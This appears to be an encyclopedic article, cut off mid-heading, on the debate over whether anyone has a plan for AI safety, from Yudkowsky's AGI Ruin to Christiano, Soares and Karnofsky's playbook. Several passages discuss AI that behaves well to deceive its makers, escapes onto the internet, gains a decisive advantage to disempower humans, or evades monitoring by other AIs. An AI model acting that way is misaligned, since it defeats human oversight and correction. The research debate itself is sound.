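# The charge that nobody has a plan for AI safety, and the case for distributed effort

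## What counts as a plan, and who is said to lack one

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns AI that nobody has built yet, which would be far more capable than people and which its makers might not be able to control. Since at least 2022, safety researchers and commentators have argued that AI companies, people who work on safety, and governments all lack a coherent plan for reaching such systems safely. An almost equally old reply to this complaint, the no-plan charge, is that when nobody can predict how AI will develop, many people working separately and adapting to new evidence may do better than one agreed plan, and that the world could come through safely without one.

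Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, published in July 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, opens with a blunt version of the charge. He writes that nobody has a plan in case AI "turns out to be real", meaning roughly in case it becomes as powerful, and as soon, as its developers expect. The suggestions he hears are to regulate a little more, to regulate a little less, or to react to things as they come up. He thinks these won't do, partly because events may move too fast, and partly because anyone who regulates or reacts has to know what they are aiming at, and people cannot even picture what AI going well would look like. He asks his readers what it would take to tell their children honestly that this generation rose to the occasion, and says that if they draw a blank, that is itself a problem.

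Alexander has a stake in the matter. His essay introduces the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), and he wrote some of the scenario's text. In the scenario, the United States and China regulate AI jointly, and humanity delays the most powerful systems until 2040. When Alexander says that "nobody has a plan", he means that nobody else has one.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all such work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims, and the dispute stems from the fear that a misaligned superintelligence could stop anyone from correcting it.

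Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its length matters because a policy of reacting to events needs enough time to react. The usual argument for a short takeoff is that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes what researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, expect this to look like. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research, each new model speeds up work on the next, and two years' progress takes two weeks, according to a summary another AI has written for the humans. If new models instead arrived about once a year, each somewhat more useful than the last, Piper thinks there would be plenty of time to adapt and make laws. Alexander fears that the world could go from basically normal to controlled by a superintelligence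 in a year or two, which he considers too fast even for a competent government.

People who defend separate efforts often appeal to deep uncertainty, a technical term with a stricter meaning than "we don't know much". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a condition in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what the probabilities are, or how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other. AI arguably qualifies on all three counts. Researchers disagree about what makes alignment hard and how likely a fast takeoff is, and some disagree about whether a world governed by well-behaved AIs would be a success or a disaster.

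For such cases RAND recommends comparing policies across a wide range of plausible futures and choosing one that holds up in most of them, instead of the one best suited to a single forecast. It also recommends designing policies to adjust as information arrives. This still involves planning, because somebody has to decide in advance what to watch for and what to change when it appears.

### Three meanings of "no plan"

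People who say there is no plan may mean that nobody has written one down. One suitable document would be enough to refute that claim.

They can also mean that the written plans are inadequate because some step would not work or depends on something that nobody knows how to do. Answering this takes an argument about the steps rather than more documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, uses the words this way. He discusses a post in which the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes a way to keep people in charge of advanced AI. Barak would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and would keep aligned AIs far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent for its type but sums it up as "The Plan is No Plan", because he finds in it gradual improvement of existing techniques,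 plus hope. Even that, he adds, would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or impose one.

Or they can mean that nobody has described the outcome. Alexander presses this part of the charge hardest, and it can hold even against an organisation with detailed procedures. A company may know exactly which tests its next model must pass and have no account of who will be in charge once superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies are in about this position. He writes that their leaders mostly know that people do not want to hand control to AIs, but the leaders have no better idea. So they speak vaguely of doing something democratic and hope that humanity, with the help of wiser AIs, will work out the rest. People can also describe an outcome, such as a happy world in 2040, and leave out how to get there.

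The same evidence can dispose of one meaning and leave another untouched. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven outside experts grades nine AI companies, offers a neat case. It records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which are documents setting out the dangers a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply. For those five, "they have written nothing down" is false. But the institute also finds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides, so "what they have written would fail" survives and perhaps gains some support. A defender who answers that second complaint by pointing to the frameworks has replied to something the critic didn't say. (For Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud the index reports no published framework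 at all, and there even the simplest form of the charge stands.)

### Whom the charge is against

It also matters who is supposed to have had the plan. Some critics fault individual researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why each of the field's research programmes is unlikely to be enough. One is that of Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team and later turned to a mathematical approach he calls heuristic arguments. The essay objects that nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has come from experiment and rough intuition, so progress in alignment will probably come the same way. That is a stronger reason to doubt the project than to say that Christiano lacks a plan, since a scientist can reasonably treat his own work as one contribution among many. The charge against a researcher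 holds only if he cannot say what anyone would do with his results if he got them.

Companies have less of an excuse for lacking a plan, because they choose what to build and when to release it, and their executives can adopt one and tell the staff to follow it. In December 2025, *Fortune* reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, believes companies chasing superintelligence lack a plan for managing it safely (Kulp, 2025). David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who sat on the institute's 2026 panel, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

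Piper says OpenAI and Anthropic do have a plan, and it worries her. By her account, they have announced that they mean to hand most of AI research to AI. OpenAI has published a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Piper objects that there is not enough human attention to oversee so many AI researchers, so people would have to rely on AIs to learn what the AIs were doing. Because she is describing a plan for building superintelligence, she hardly contradicts Tegmark, who is asking for a plan for surviving it.

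The charge is harder to assess against the safety field, because the field has no executive and no agreed membership. *Have we already lost*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews what it presents as the safety community's plan in 2024 and concludes that the community largely carried it out, though not everything went as hoped. One reader replied that this felt like the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, rather than the whole field's. If the reader is right, the post shows that a group within the field had a plan and acted on it. In that case, facts about 2024 can't settle whether the field itself had a plan, because that depends on how many people must share a plan before it counts as the field's.

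Some people who take governments' warnings about AI seriously accuse those governments of lacking a plan. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein made this charge in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Klein said that policy conversations begin with the claim that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive within two or three years, then become vague when someone asks what to do about it. He said nobody could quite explain what was needed beyond controls on chip exports.

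Buchanan answered that a government can consistently expect a technology to arrive soon and not have a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said it should understand what it is doing, and why, before it acts, and that meanwhile it can take the few steps that look good on almost any view. He counted chip controls among those steps because they gain time, and said his colleagues had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute to prepare whoever governed next. His answer is a small version of the case for distributed effort, made by an official defending his record. He did not claim that the administration had a plan for AGI, only that it did not yet need a detailed one.

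### Plans, playbooks and lists of projects

How much Buchanan concedes depends on what a plan is. In the sense that matters here, a plan is a stated sequence of steps meant to lead from the present to a described safe outcome. The steps depend on each other. Suppose a company intends to build AI of about human ability that is safe enough to use, then have it do alignment research, then apply the results to more capable systems. If the first system is misaligned in a way the company didn't detect, the later steps are worth little, however well the company prepared them.

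A playbook, a word that the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky applied to AI risk in 2023, is a set of separate measures, each useful even if the others fail. For example, better computer security makes a powerful AI harder to steal whether or not anyone makes progress on alignment. But there is no guarantee that the measures together will be enough for safety.

A list of research projects is less than either, because it records what people are working on but not why. Sometimes the stated purposes are the only difference between a list and a plan. *Have we already lost* recalls a 2024 programme that included tests of dangerous abilities ("evals"), alignment and control techniques for present-day systems, and early work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside an AI model. Those items alone are a list, but the programme begins to look like a plan once the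 post gives reasons for them. The tests were meant to buy time by building political will and by making it possible for companies to promise to hold back under stated conditions. Interpretability was a long shot that people could explore now so that AI systems could do most of the work later.

Critics and defenders can even agree that a piece of work is valuable and still disagree about whether it counts as part of a plan. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* praises the tests that Christiano's organisation was developing, but does not count them as a serious attempt on the technical problem because, it argues, they only buy time. Someone who regards buying time as a step in the plan would include the tests in the count.

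A strategy can also exist without anyone having laid it down. In ordinary speech a strategy is something people intend and then carry out. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, call this a deliberate strategy. They contrast it with an emergent strategy, a consistent pattern in what an organisation does that forms without anyone having intended it, and place real strategies on a continuum between the two. Near the deliberate end, leaders state precise intentions and control how others carry them out. Further along, in an umbrella strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others decide what to do inside them. Further still, in a consensus strategy, people adjust to one another until they converge on a pattern that no central authority chose. Defenders of distributed effort have something like these looser kinds in mind when they say that the safety field can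 manage without an agreed plan. The comparison is imperfect because Mintzberg and Waters were writing about organisations, whose members share an employer, while the people working on AI safety include employees of rival companies. Separate efforts also count as an emergent strategy only if they form a consistent pattern, which may not happen even after years of work.

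## June 2022: Yudkowsky's charge and the first replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had worried about AI for about two decades when he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Most of its 43 numbered items explain why nobody is likely to solve alignment in time. People still cite the items by number when they argue about the list, and *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* revisits it.

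Item 42 begins "There's no plan." Yudkowsky writes that surviving worlds, the possible histories in which people live through the arrival of AGI, have a written, non-secret plan for survival by this point, and in fact had one several decades earlier. In the actual world, he says, he can immediately point to large holes in every candidate plan. He adds that most organisations have no plan at all, because he hasn't taken the time to yell at them personally.

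Item 43 describes how people behave in the worlds that survive. Key people there look for flaws in their own plans, whereas people in our world propose solutions and consider it somebody else's job to prove them wrong. Half of those who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead. When someone raises a problem that might kill everybody later, colleagues offer a way to solve it or a reason it shouldn't arise, rather than shrugging and asking how anyone could be sure.

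Yudkowsky doesn't think a plan is enough, and he ends the list by saying that many of the better worlds, which have plans, will die anyway. He doesn't ask for guarantees either, and says he would accept an AGI that did its job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Item 42 therefore treats the missing plan as a symptom. How alarming the symptom is depends on how much more common it is in doomed worlds than in surviving ones. Suppose 80% of doomed worlds lack a plan and 10% of surviving worlds do. Then learning that ours lacks one divides its odds of survival by eight. If the figures are 95% and 90%, the odds hardly change. Nobody can observe these frequencies, so the figures have to come from an argument about why survival would require a plan.

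### Why the plan would have to come first

Yudkowsky gives the parts of that argument in other items, though item 42 itself doesn't include it. People usually solve hard technical problems by trying things, watching them fail and fixing them, so in most fields a missing plan does little harm. With AGI, there will be a first time that somebody runs a system able to kill everyone, which Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. If that system is misaligned, nobody will be left to fix it. Whatever makes the system safe must be in place beforehand, so somebody must already have worked it out in detail.

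Yudkowsky accepts the part about ordinary problems. He says that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, researchers would find out which ideas worked. If people had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple methods that proved robust, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, human science could solve alignment, but the problem is deadly because there are no retries and little time. He expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to as well.

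One of Yudkowsky's own examples, though, suggests that an early plan for surviving AGI would probably be bad. He quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought a well-chosen group of scientists could make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. He uses it to argue that newcomers to a problem are too hopeful until they fail, and that with AGI the failure will kill them. But the Dartmouth proposal was itself a plan, written before anyone had done the experiments. Yudkowsky wants researchers to adopt the pessimism of a field's veterans in advance, which might give a plan better assumptions but wouldn't supply the facts that experiments would provide.

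The next part of the argument holds only if there is a critical try. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties it to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes the case in which a single AI agent has this ability from three others. Most of Yudkowsky's examples involve a single system, such as one that gets onto the internet without permission and pays a person to mix the ingredients of a microscopic machine, or one that hacks computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself.

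Some critics object to the word "first" because people will probably have built and tried to align many general AI systems before the critical try. This objection is only to the name. Failure on that try would still be final, as Yudkowsky's main critics in 2022 mostly accepted.

Even so, it doesn't follow that a detailed plan has to come first, because people who get only one chance at something may still have rehearsed it many times. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which worked the first time because people had practised in lower-stakes settings similar enough to teach them what they needed. Apollo also had plenty of detailed plans, so it doesn't show that a project can succeed without them. To rule out success through rehearsal, Yudkowsky needs a further premise, that rehearsals with weaker AI will leave out something essential.

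Mowshowitz put that premise strongly in *On AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 commentary, which restates the list as numbered claims. One claim is that attempts that can't kill you aren't real attempts and don't show whether your solution works. He wrote that he fully agreed with it for all practical purposes.

Yudkowsky's own version is milder. He says that people can learn a lot from less powerful systems, but that many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in them. His example in item 13 is an AI that behaves well to deceive its makers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, he says, then around half of all the problems will appear only after AIs have begun to hide things. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still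 worked in a much stronger system. He makes clear that the "half" follows from a guess about the order of events, but the difficulty he describes doesn't depend on the number.

However, this premise also weakens the case for a plan if it is taken too far, because planners need knowledge to work from. If experiments on weak systems reveal little about strong ones, the plan rests on theory alone. If they reveal a great deal, people can keep experimenting and adjusting right up to the critical try. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something in between, where the evidence from weak systems misleads people who adjust step by step but not careful thinkers. That could well be true, but acting on it would mean putting a lot of trust in reasoning that nobody has been able to check against the systems it is about.

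### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose work on heuristic arguments the forum critic found too mathematical, replied on 19 June. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them without supporting argument. He still thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In the comments, he put the risk of losing control this way at "more like 20% than 99.99%".

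Christiano first objects that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. He accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for understanding AI systems that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. Christiano expects them to make progress on all of these by ordinary research and development.

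This is a little unfair to *AGI Ruin*, because Yudkowsky does say that people can learn from weaker systems. It fits Mowshowitz's restatement better. The two men's actual disagreement is about how much of what matters will show up in time.

Christiano replies that people can study deception in advance, and that its power to hide other problems matters less than it seems to. He argues that if researchers fail to solve deception, everyone dies regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can then see those problems and work on them. This works only if researchers can tell when they have solved deception, and an AI that had learned to deceive them better might look much the same from the outside.

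He also doubts that AI training will involve a sudden leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

Christiano complains that Yudkowsky moves from "this technique doesn't immediately solve the problem" to "research on this technique won't help". Showing that a line of research will fail requires considering all the ways later researchers might carry it out. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is right to be open-minded about how future AIs might cause trouble, but is not as open-minded about how future humans might prevent it. This matters for the "gaping holes" in item 42, because a hole that Yudkowsky can point to today is a reason not to rely on the plan today, but doesn't show that nobody can fill it.

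Christiano nevertheless concedes much of item 42. He writes that no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He says the situation is roughly that if alignment turns out to be a real problem, people will learn a lot about it and improve their approach. If the problem is severe and emerges quickly, he says, it would be better to have a clearer plan further in advance. People would still have to adapt, but they would start from a plan that looked workable on paper.

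He considers half of that condition quite likely to hold. Elsewhere in the post he says AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, and that there is a real chance it will take only months. He says people mostly don't know how severe the problem is.

He also concedes that the normal process of trial and error, in which failures force people to fix things, may not start by itself. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. If he is right, the strongest case for a plan concerns the institutions. Even if researchers discovered everything they needed in time, somebody would still have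 to decide to wait for their results and persuade competitors to wait too.

### The Wright brothers

Christiano answered item 42 in three sentences. He didn't think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky was looking for, he didn't think Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in the real world, and he saw no particular reason to defer to him on the subject.

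In the comments, a reader asked Christiano what the plan was, presuming he thought there was one that fell short of Yudkowsky's standards. The reader guessed that Christiano saw the same holes as Yudkowsky but had ideas for filling them, and that the plan was to keep working on them and not deploy powerful AGI until they were filled. The reader added that a written plan that wasn't secret would be a comfort.

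Christiano answered that most worlds, "surviving or not", don't have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky was asking about. In terms of the odds above, he was saying that surviving worlds lack plans nearly as often as doomed ones, so lacking a plan is only weak evidence of doom. In the best worlds, he said, people do have many good plans and have studied in depth where each would lead, although other things may influence their decisions more. This is consistent with his first claim if such worlds are rare and most surviving worlds get by without a plan. He would give the best possible world a very low probability of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle, presumably because people there would find this out and not build the AI.

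Another commenter thought the disagreement was about how much detail something needs to count as a plan. In the commenter's view, "Keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved" is a plan of a sort, and whether it has a gap depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky seemed to consider detailed plans very useful for making progress, and disagreed, because the Wright brothers' successful plan for solving flight probably wouldn't have counted as a plan by his standards.

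Somebody replied that this got Yudkowsky wrong. He agrees that trial and error usually works very well, and he doesn't claim that plans are generally very useful for solving problems. He claims that trial and error won't work for alignment, because people have to get alignment right the first time, and that detailed plans are therefore the only hope.

That is a fair account of Yudkowsky's position, and the analogy as it stands fails against it, because a crash could kill a pilot but left other people free to build another aeroplane. Christiano's side could make better use of how the Wrights worked than of the bare fact that they succeeded without much of a plan. The Wrights tested parts of the problem separately and collected their own aerodynamic data in a wind tunnel, so they needed relatively few dangerous flights to learn how to control an aircraft. They also calculated that their machine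 would fly before they flew it. This approach let them make most of their mistakes where mistakes did little harm. Doing the same for alignment would require an equivalent of the wind tunnel that was informative about an AI that might behave differently once it was able to win. Yudkowsky and Christiano already disagreed about whether that was possible.

Christiano also rejected most of the reader's guess about his plan. He wrote that people don't know whether the ideas that now seem obvious will work with effort, and he didn't think there was a plan that would work with acceptably high probability and hold up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. He also wouldn't say there was a plan to hold back powerful AGI until the holes were filled, though he said many people hoped for that and had thought a bit about how to build enough consensus to delay deployment by six months to two years if things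 looked risky. He guessed that if alignment is hard, whatever people end up doing won't follow any existing plan very closely, whether they succeed or fail. He and Yudkowsky therefore mostly agreed that there was no good plan, but disagreed about what that meant.

### Eight answers from DeepMind

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their views on all 43 items. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives their comments and their ratings, from "agree" to "disagree", without saying who gave which. Item 42 was one of the four items the team disagreed with most. But the respondents largely agreed with other items, for instance that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some alignment problems appear only in dangerous settings.

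They jointly explained that the kind of plan they imagined Yudkowsky had in mind didn't seem necessary for a world to survive. Only two respondents commented individually on item 42. One called it unclear, not knowing "how overdetermined building dangerous AGI is". This seems to mean that a world needs a plan to survive if almost every path leads to somebody building dangerous AGI, but might otherwise survive by luck. The other disagreed with the item, saying that it depended on the meaning of "plan", but that on any meaning either there was a plan or many surviving worlds didn't have one.

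The second comment makes a strong, short objection to item 42. If "plan" is defined loosely enough to include "do the research and hold back if it goes badly", our world arguably has one. Under a strict definition it has none, but perhaps many surviving worlds have none either. Yudkowsky needs a single definition under which nearly all surviving worlds have a plan and ours doesn't. Requiring the plan to be written and public isn't enough, since any company can publish a document. His standard therefore depends on the plan having no gaping holes, and he decides what counts as one.

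A commenter under Christiano's post argued that people stop proposing plans when a respected figure says he is tired of having to critique everybody's plans, and thought this had already done damage. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky urged anyone who thought they had a solution to speak up.

In the survey, all the respondents who commented on the first critical try answered "mostly agree", but two called the claim misleading and pointed to Christiano's distinction between having one try and learning nothing beforehand. Another said that the claim is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction. On item 13, about problems that won't appear in weak systems, one respondent mostly agreed, one wasn't sure, and one mostly disagreed because they expected researchers to see the problems demonstrated early.

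Eight people on one team can't represent the whole field, and these eight worked for the kind of company that Yudkowsky accuses in item 42 of having no plan. The method was also flawed, since some respondents rated Yudkowsky's original text and others rated short summaries. The summary of item 42 said only that surviving worlds "probably" have a plan by this point, and left out that the plan is written, public and decades old. The summary of item 43 left out the habit of looking for flaws in one's own plans, so the survey didn't measure agreement with that. The team itself noted that people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with its implications for risk, and that one score had to cover both. The person who ran the survey later wrote that the general pattern probably still held, but that nobody had rerun the survey and other groups didn't seem to have done their own. The survey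 does show that people could take the danger seriously, accept much of the list and still reject item 42, but it doesn't show how many did.

### Pivotal acts

People disagree about plans partly because they disagree about what a plan has to achieve. In item 6 Yudkowsky says that whoever first has AGI must use it for a pivotal act, a single very large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. In item 7 he adds that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything powerful enough to stop every other AGI project is too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

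He therefore tests any alignment proposal by asking how it would align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many clever-sounding proposals fail at once, he says, because the system either couldn't do this or wouldn't be easy to align. He says people often avoid the test by staying vague about what the AI is for, which lets them imagine a strong AI when told theirs would be useless and a weak one when told it would be dangerous.

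If a pivotal act is necessary, the case for distributed effort is weak. Many modest contributions might each do some good, but somebody would still build the dangerous system a little later.

Christiano thinks the whole notion is misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could shorten the period of danger by advancing alignment research, by convincingly showing how risky unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy", the opportunities an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive. He also points out that a laboratory with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary influence on policy is much more likely to work, though he admits that success would be unusual by historical standards.

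One commenter replied that people may never let their aligned AIs use the free energy. They might not trust a supposedly aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons or to improve itself without limit, whereas an AI that had escaped control would go ahead. Or the only effective defence might involve releasing tiny machines that harm wildlife and cross national borders, and governments might refuse. This is a strong objection to relying on aligned AIs to use the free energy first, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's other two routes, research and persuasion.

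The DeepMind respondents agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but they didn't accept that this requires a discrete, unilateral act by a few people. One of them thought Yudkowsky had the situation nearly backwards, because only a tiny group wants to build a very ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority would support building many more limited systems instead. The task would then be to help that majority restrain the few, and many people could work on it without following a single plan.

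Three of the four comments on item 7 agreed that no weak act could do what Yudkowsky requires, with caveats about how he defines the requirement. They mostly accepted his estimate of how much power one group would need to stop everybody else, but it remained an open question whether one group has to do this.

### Soares goes through the plans

In item 42, Yudkowsky says that the existing plans have obvious holes, but he mostly doesn't go through them. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, did so a month later in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), where he asks whether each of a series of research proposals addresses a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to extend to many new areas but its alignment won't, and that much of the alignment it seemed to have will break. He compares this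 to how evolution shaped humans to have offspring, but humans invented birth control once they were clever enough.

He complains that most of the proposals assume this problem away or try to bypass it. He says that the people in his dialogues are imaginary and that he is probably misunderstanding some proposals in important ways. He considers everyone whose plan he discusses highly commendable for trying. He also endorses some of the work, such as interpretability, but doubts that it will be enough.

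One of the proposals is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a research programme at Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. As Soares presents it, developers would train a second component alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including whether it has started to consider deception. They could then use those reports to train the bad behaviour out.

Soares sees two ways for this to fail after the sharp left turn. The AI may have gained its new abilities outside gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train such systems, much as humans gained most of their technical knowledge through culture rather than genes. The developers may then be unable to train out the bad behaviour quickly. Or the AI's concepts may change so fast that the reporting component stops understanding them. He compares this to someone who scans mammal brains throughout their evolution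 and learns to interpret the scans, but finds the tools useless when one species starts doing abstract mathematics. If the reporting component does keep up, it has itself become a powerful system that people must keep honest.

Christiano replied in the comments that his group does consider abilities that come from elsewhere. It writes down particular ways an AI could become capable far outside its training, such as reasoning from a causal model of the world, following longer chains of logic, or continuing to learn from trial and error after release. It then asks whether a proposed alignment method would extend to the same situations, and adds any gap to its list of problems. He added that the group aims to update the reporter with every small step of the AI's training, so the reporter isn't a separate mind that has to decode an alien one. The question is how to find a good reporter after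 a step, given a good one before it. He found Soares's description of the sharp left turn too vague to show where this approach would fail.

This is relevant to item 43 as well as item 42. In his June post Christiano had noted that the centre's report on ELK discusses at least ten difficulties that are as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that about half of the report's difficulties also appear there. His group had looked for flaws in its own proposal and published what it found, which is how Yudkowsky says key people behave in surviving worlds. But this is only one group, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that it was an exception.

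The argument with Soares turned to method. Christiano wanted to take the hardest difficulties that people can state concretely and work on those. A commenter objected that this method is bound to fail if stating the problem correctly is itself the hard part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant only that people can give examples of a difficulty and say where it would defeat a particular approach. He compared his critics to a sceptic who tells a cryptographer not to bother with a known kind of attack, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He said that existing alignment strategies fail for much more basic reasons than a sharp left turn, and that he knew of none that survived the concrete difficulties and then failed for that vaguer reason.

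According to another commenter, Christiano complained that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't supply concrete problems, while they complained that he and others didn't supply concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed. He said his group was writing down actual algorithms and then trying to produce examples in which those algorithms did the wrong thing.

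## 2023: Karnofsky's playbook and the case for many separate efforts

Christiano denied that surviving worlds need a plan, but he said little about how people should choose their work without one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took up that question in June 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He sometimes heard people ask what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and he answered that he didn't think in terms of a plan (Karnofsky, 2023).

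Karnofsky says people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and can succeed only by bringing about several things that wouldn't happen otherwise. Starting a company is one example, since nobody ends up with a company by doing nothing, and a founder can list what has to get done. He thinks AI risk is different because there is a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem stop growing and nobody in them has a surprising insight. He adds that nobody should relax, because a nontrivial chance is obviously not good enough.

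He therefore looks for measures that would help a little if they had some success and a lot if they had a lot, even if people badly neglected the other measures. These make up his playbook. People can try several plays and do more of whatever works, and he thinks most people can reasonably choose by personal fit. He considers this "about as much of a 'plan' as we need for the time being".

### The four plays

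In alignment research, the small win depends partly on luck. If the first AIs of roughly human ability turn out to be easy to align, modest progress could be enough, such as giving them fewer chances to score well in training by deceiving their supervisors. One convincing demonstration of an AI that behaved well only to hide its aims would also strengthen the case for regulation. The large win is a technique that works on systems far beyond human ability and costs companies little, so that aligned AIs come to greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

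Karnofsky imagines standards and monitoring starting with a crude voluntary rule. If an AI seems able to copy itself and keep going on its own, the company must not release it or train a much larger one without strong assurances about security and alignment. Companies could find ways around the rule, but he thinks the risk of bad publicity and unhappy employees would make them more careful. In the large win, governments hire the people who set and audited the voluntary standards, and copy their methods into law. The United States might then enforce the rules abroad, by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare.

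The third play is a successful AI company that is more careful than its rivals. Even a moderately competitive one could pay for alignment research, develop practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience and credibility. A company with a lead of several months could have its AIs do huge amounts of alignment research, or gather strong evidence of danger if that research proved impossible.

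Karnofsky calls this the trickiest play on the list and the one with the worst downside, because it is hard to tell whether a company's leaders will behave well. He also discloses a conflict of interest here. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which he says may affect his views. A reader who discounts this play for that reason can still accept the other three, which is an advantage of arguing for several plays.

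The last play is information security. Karnofsky thinks a handful of very good specialists could make stealing a powerful AI difficult and unreliable for a state, and that a delay of even a few months could matter. The only large win he sees here, which he calls "somewhat far-fetched", is an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AIs significantly more capable than people.

Information security therefore meets only part of his test. The other large wins also depend on each other more than the small ones do. A lead of several months helps much less if a rival can steal the model, and an alignment technique that takes few resources helps only if companies adopt it, which standards could require. The claim that each play works alone is most convincing for the small wins.

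### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why the default odds matter so much. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 40% and each of four separate measures removes 15% of whatever risk remains. Together they leave a risk of 0.40 × 0.85⁴, or about 21%. Doubling the effect of one measure to 30% would lower that to about 17%, while if nobody worked on one of the measures, the risk would be about 25%.

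In this case, people can act without waiting for each other. A measure reduces the risk slightly more when the others are missing. One measure on its own lowers it from 40% to 34%, while the fourth to arrive lowers it from about 25% to 21%. An agreed plan might still direct people to the most effective measures, but their work reduces the risk without one.

If survival requires four things, each with an independent chance of 50%, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Raising one of those chances to 90% increases the total only to 11%, while raising all four to 90% increases it to 66%.

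Here the value of each person's work depends on everyone else's. Raising one chance from 50% to 90% adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance of success if the other three are at 50%, but 29 points if they are at 90%. If one of the four can't happen, work on the rest achieves nothing. One of the four may go undone if everyone chooses by personal fit, so somebody has to identify the four, check that people are working on each, and find people for any that are neglected.

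Needing several things to go right doesn't by itself create a need for a plan, however. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They point out that survival requires preventing all five, which is true by definition. But suppose, again inventing the numbers, that the world has an independent 95% chance of avoiding each one without special effort. Then it avoids all five about 77% of the time. If each chance is 50%, it avoids all five about 3% of the time. The world fails by default, like Karnofsky's founder, only in the second case.

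### Spreading work over easy and impossible versions of the problem

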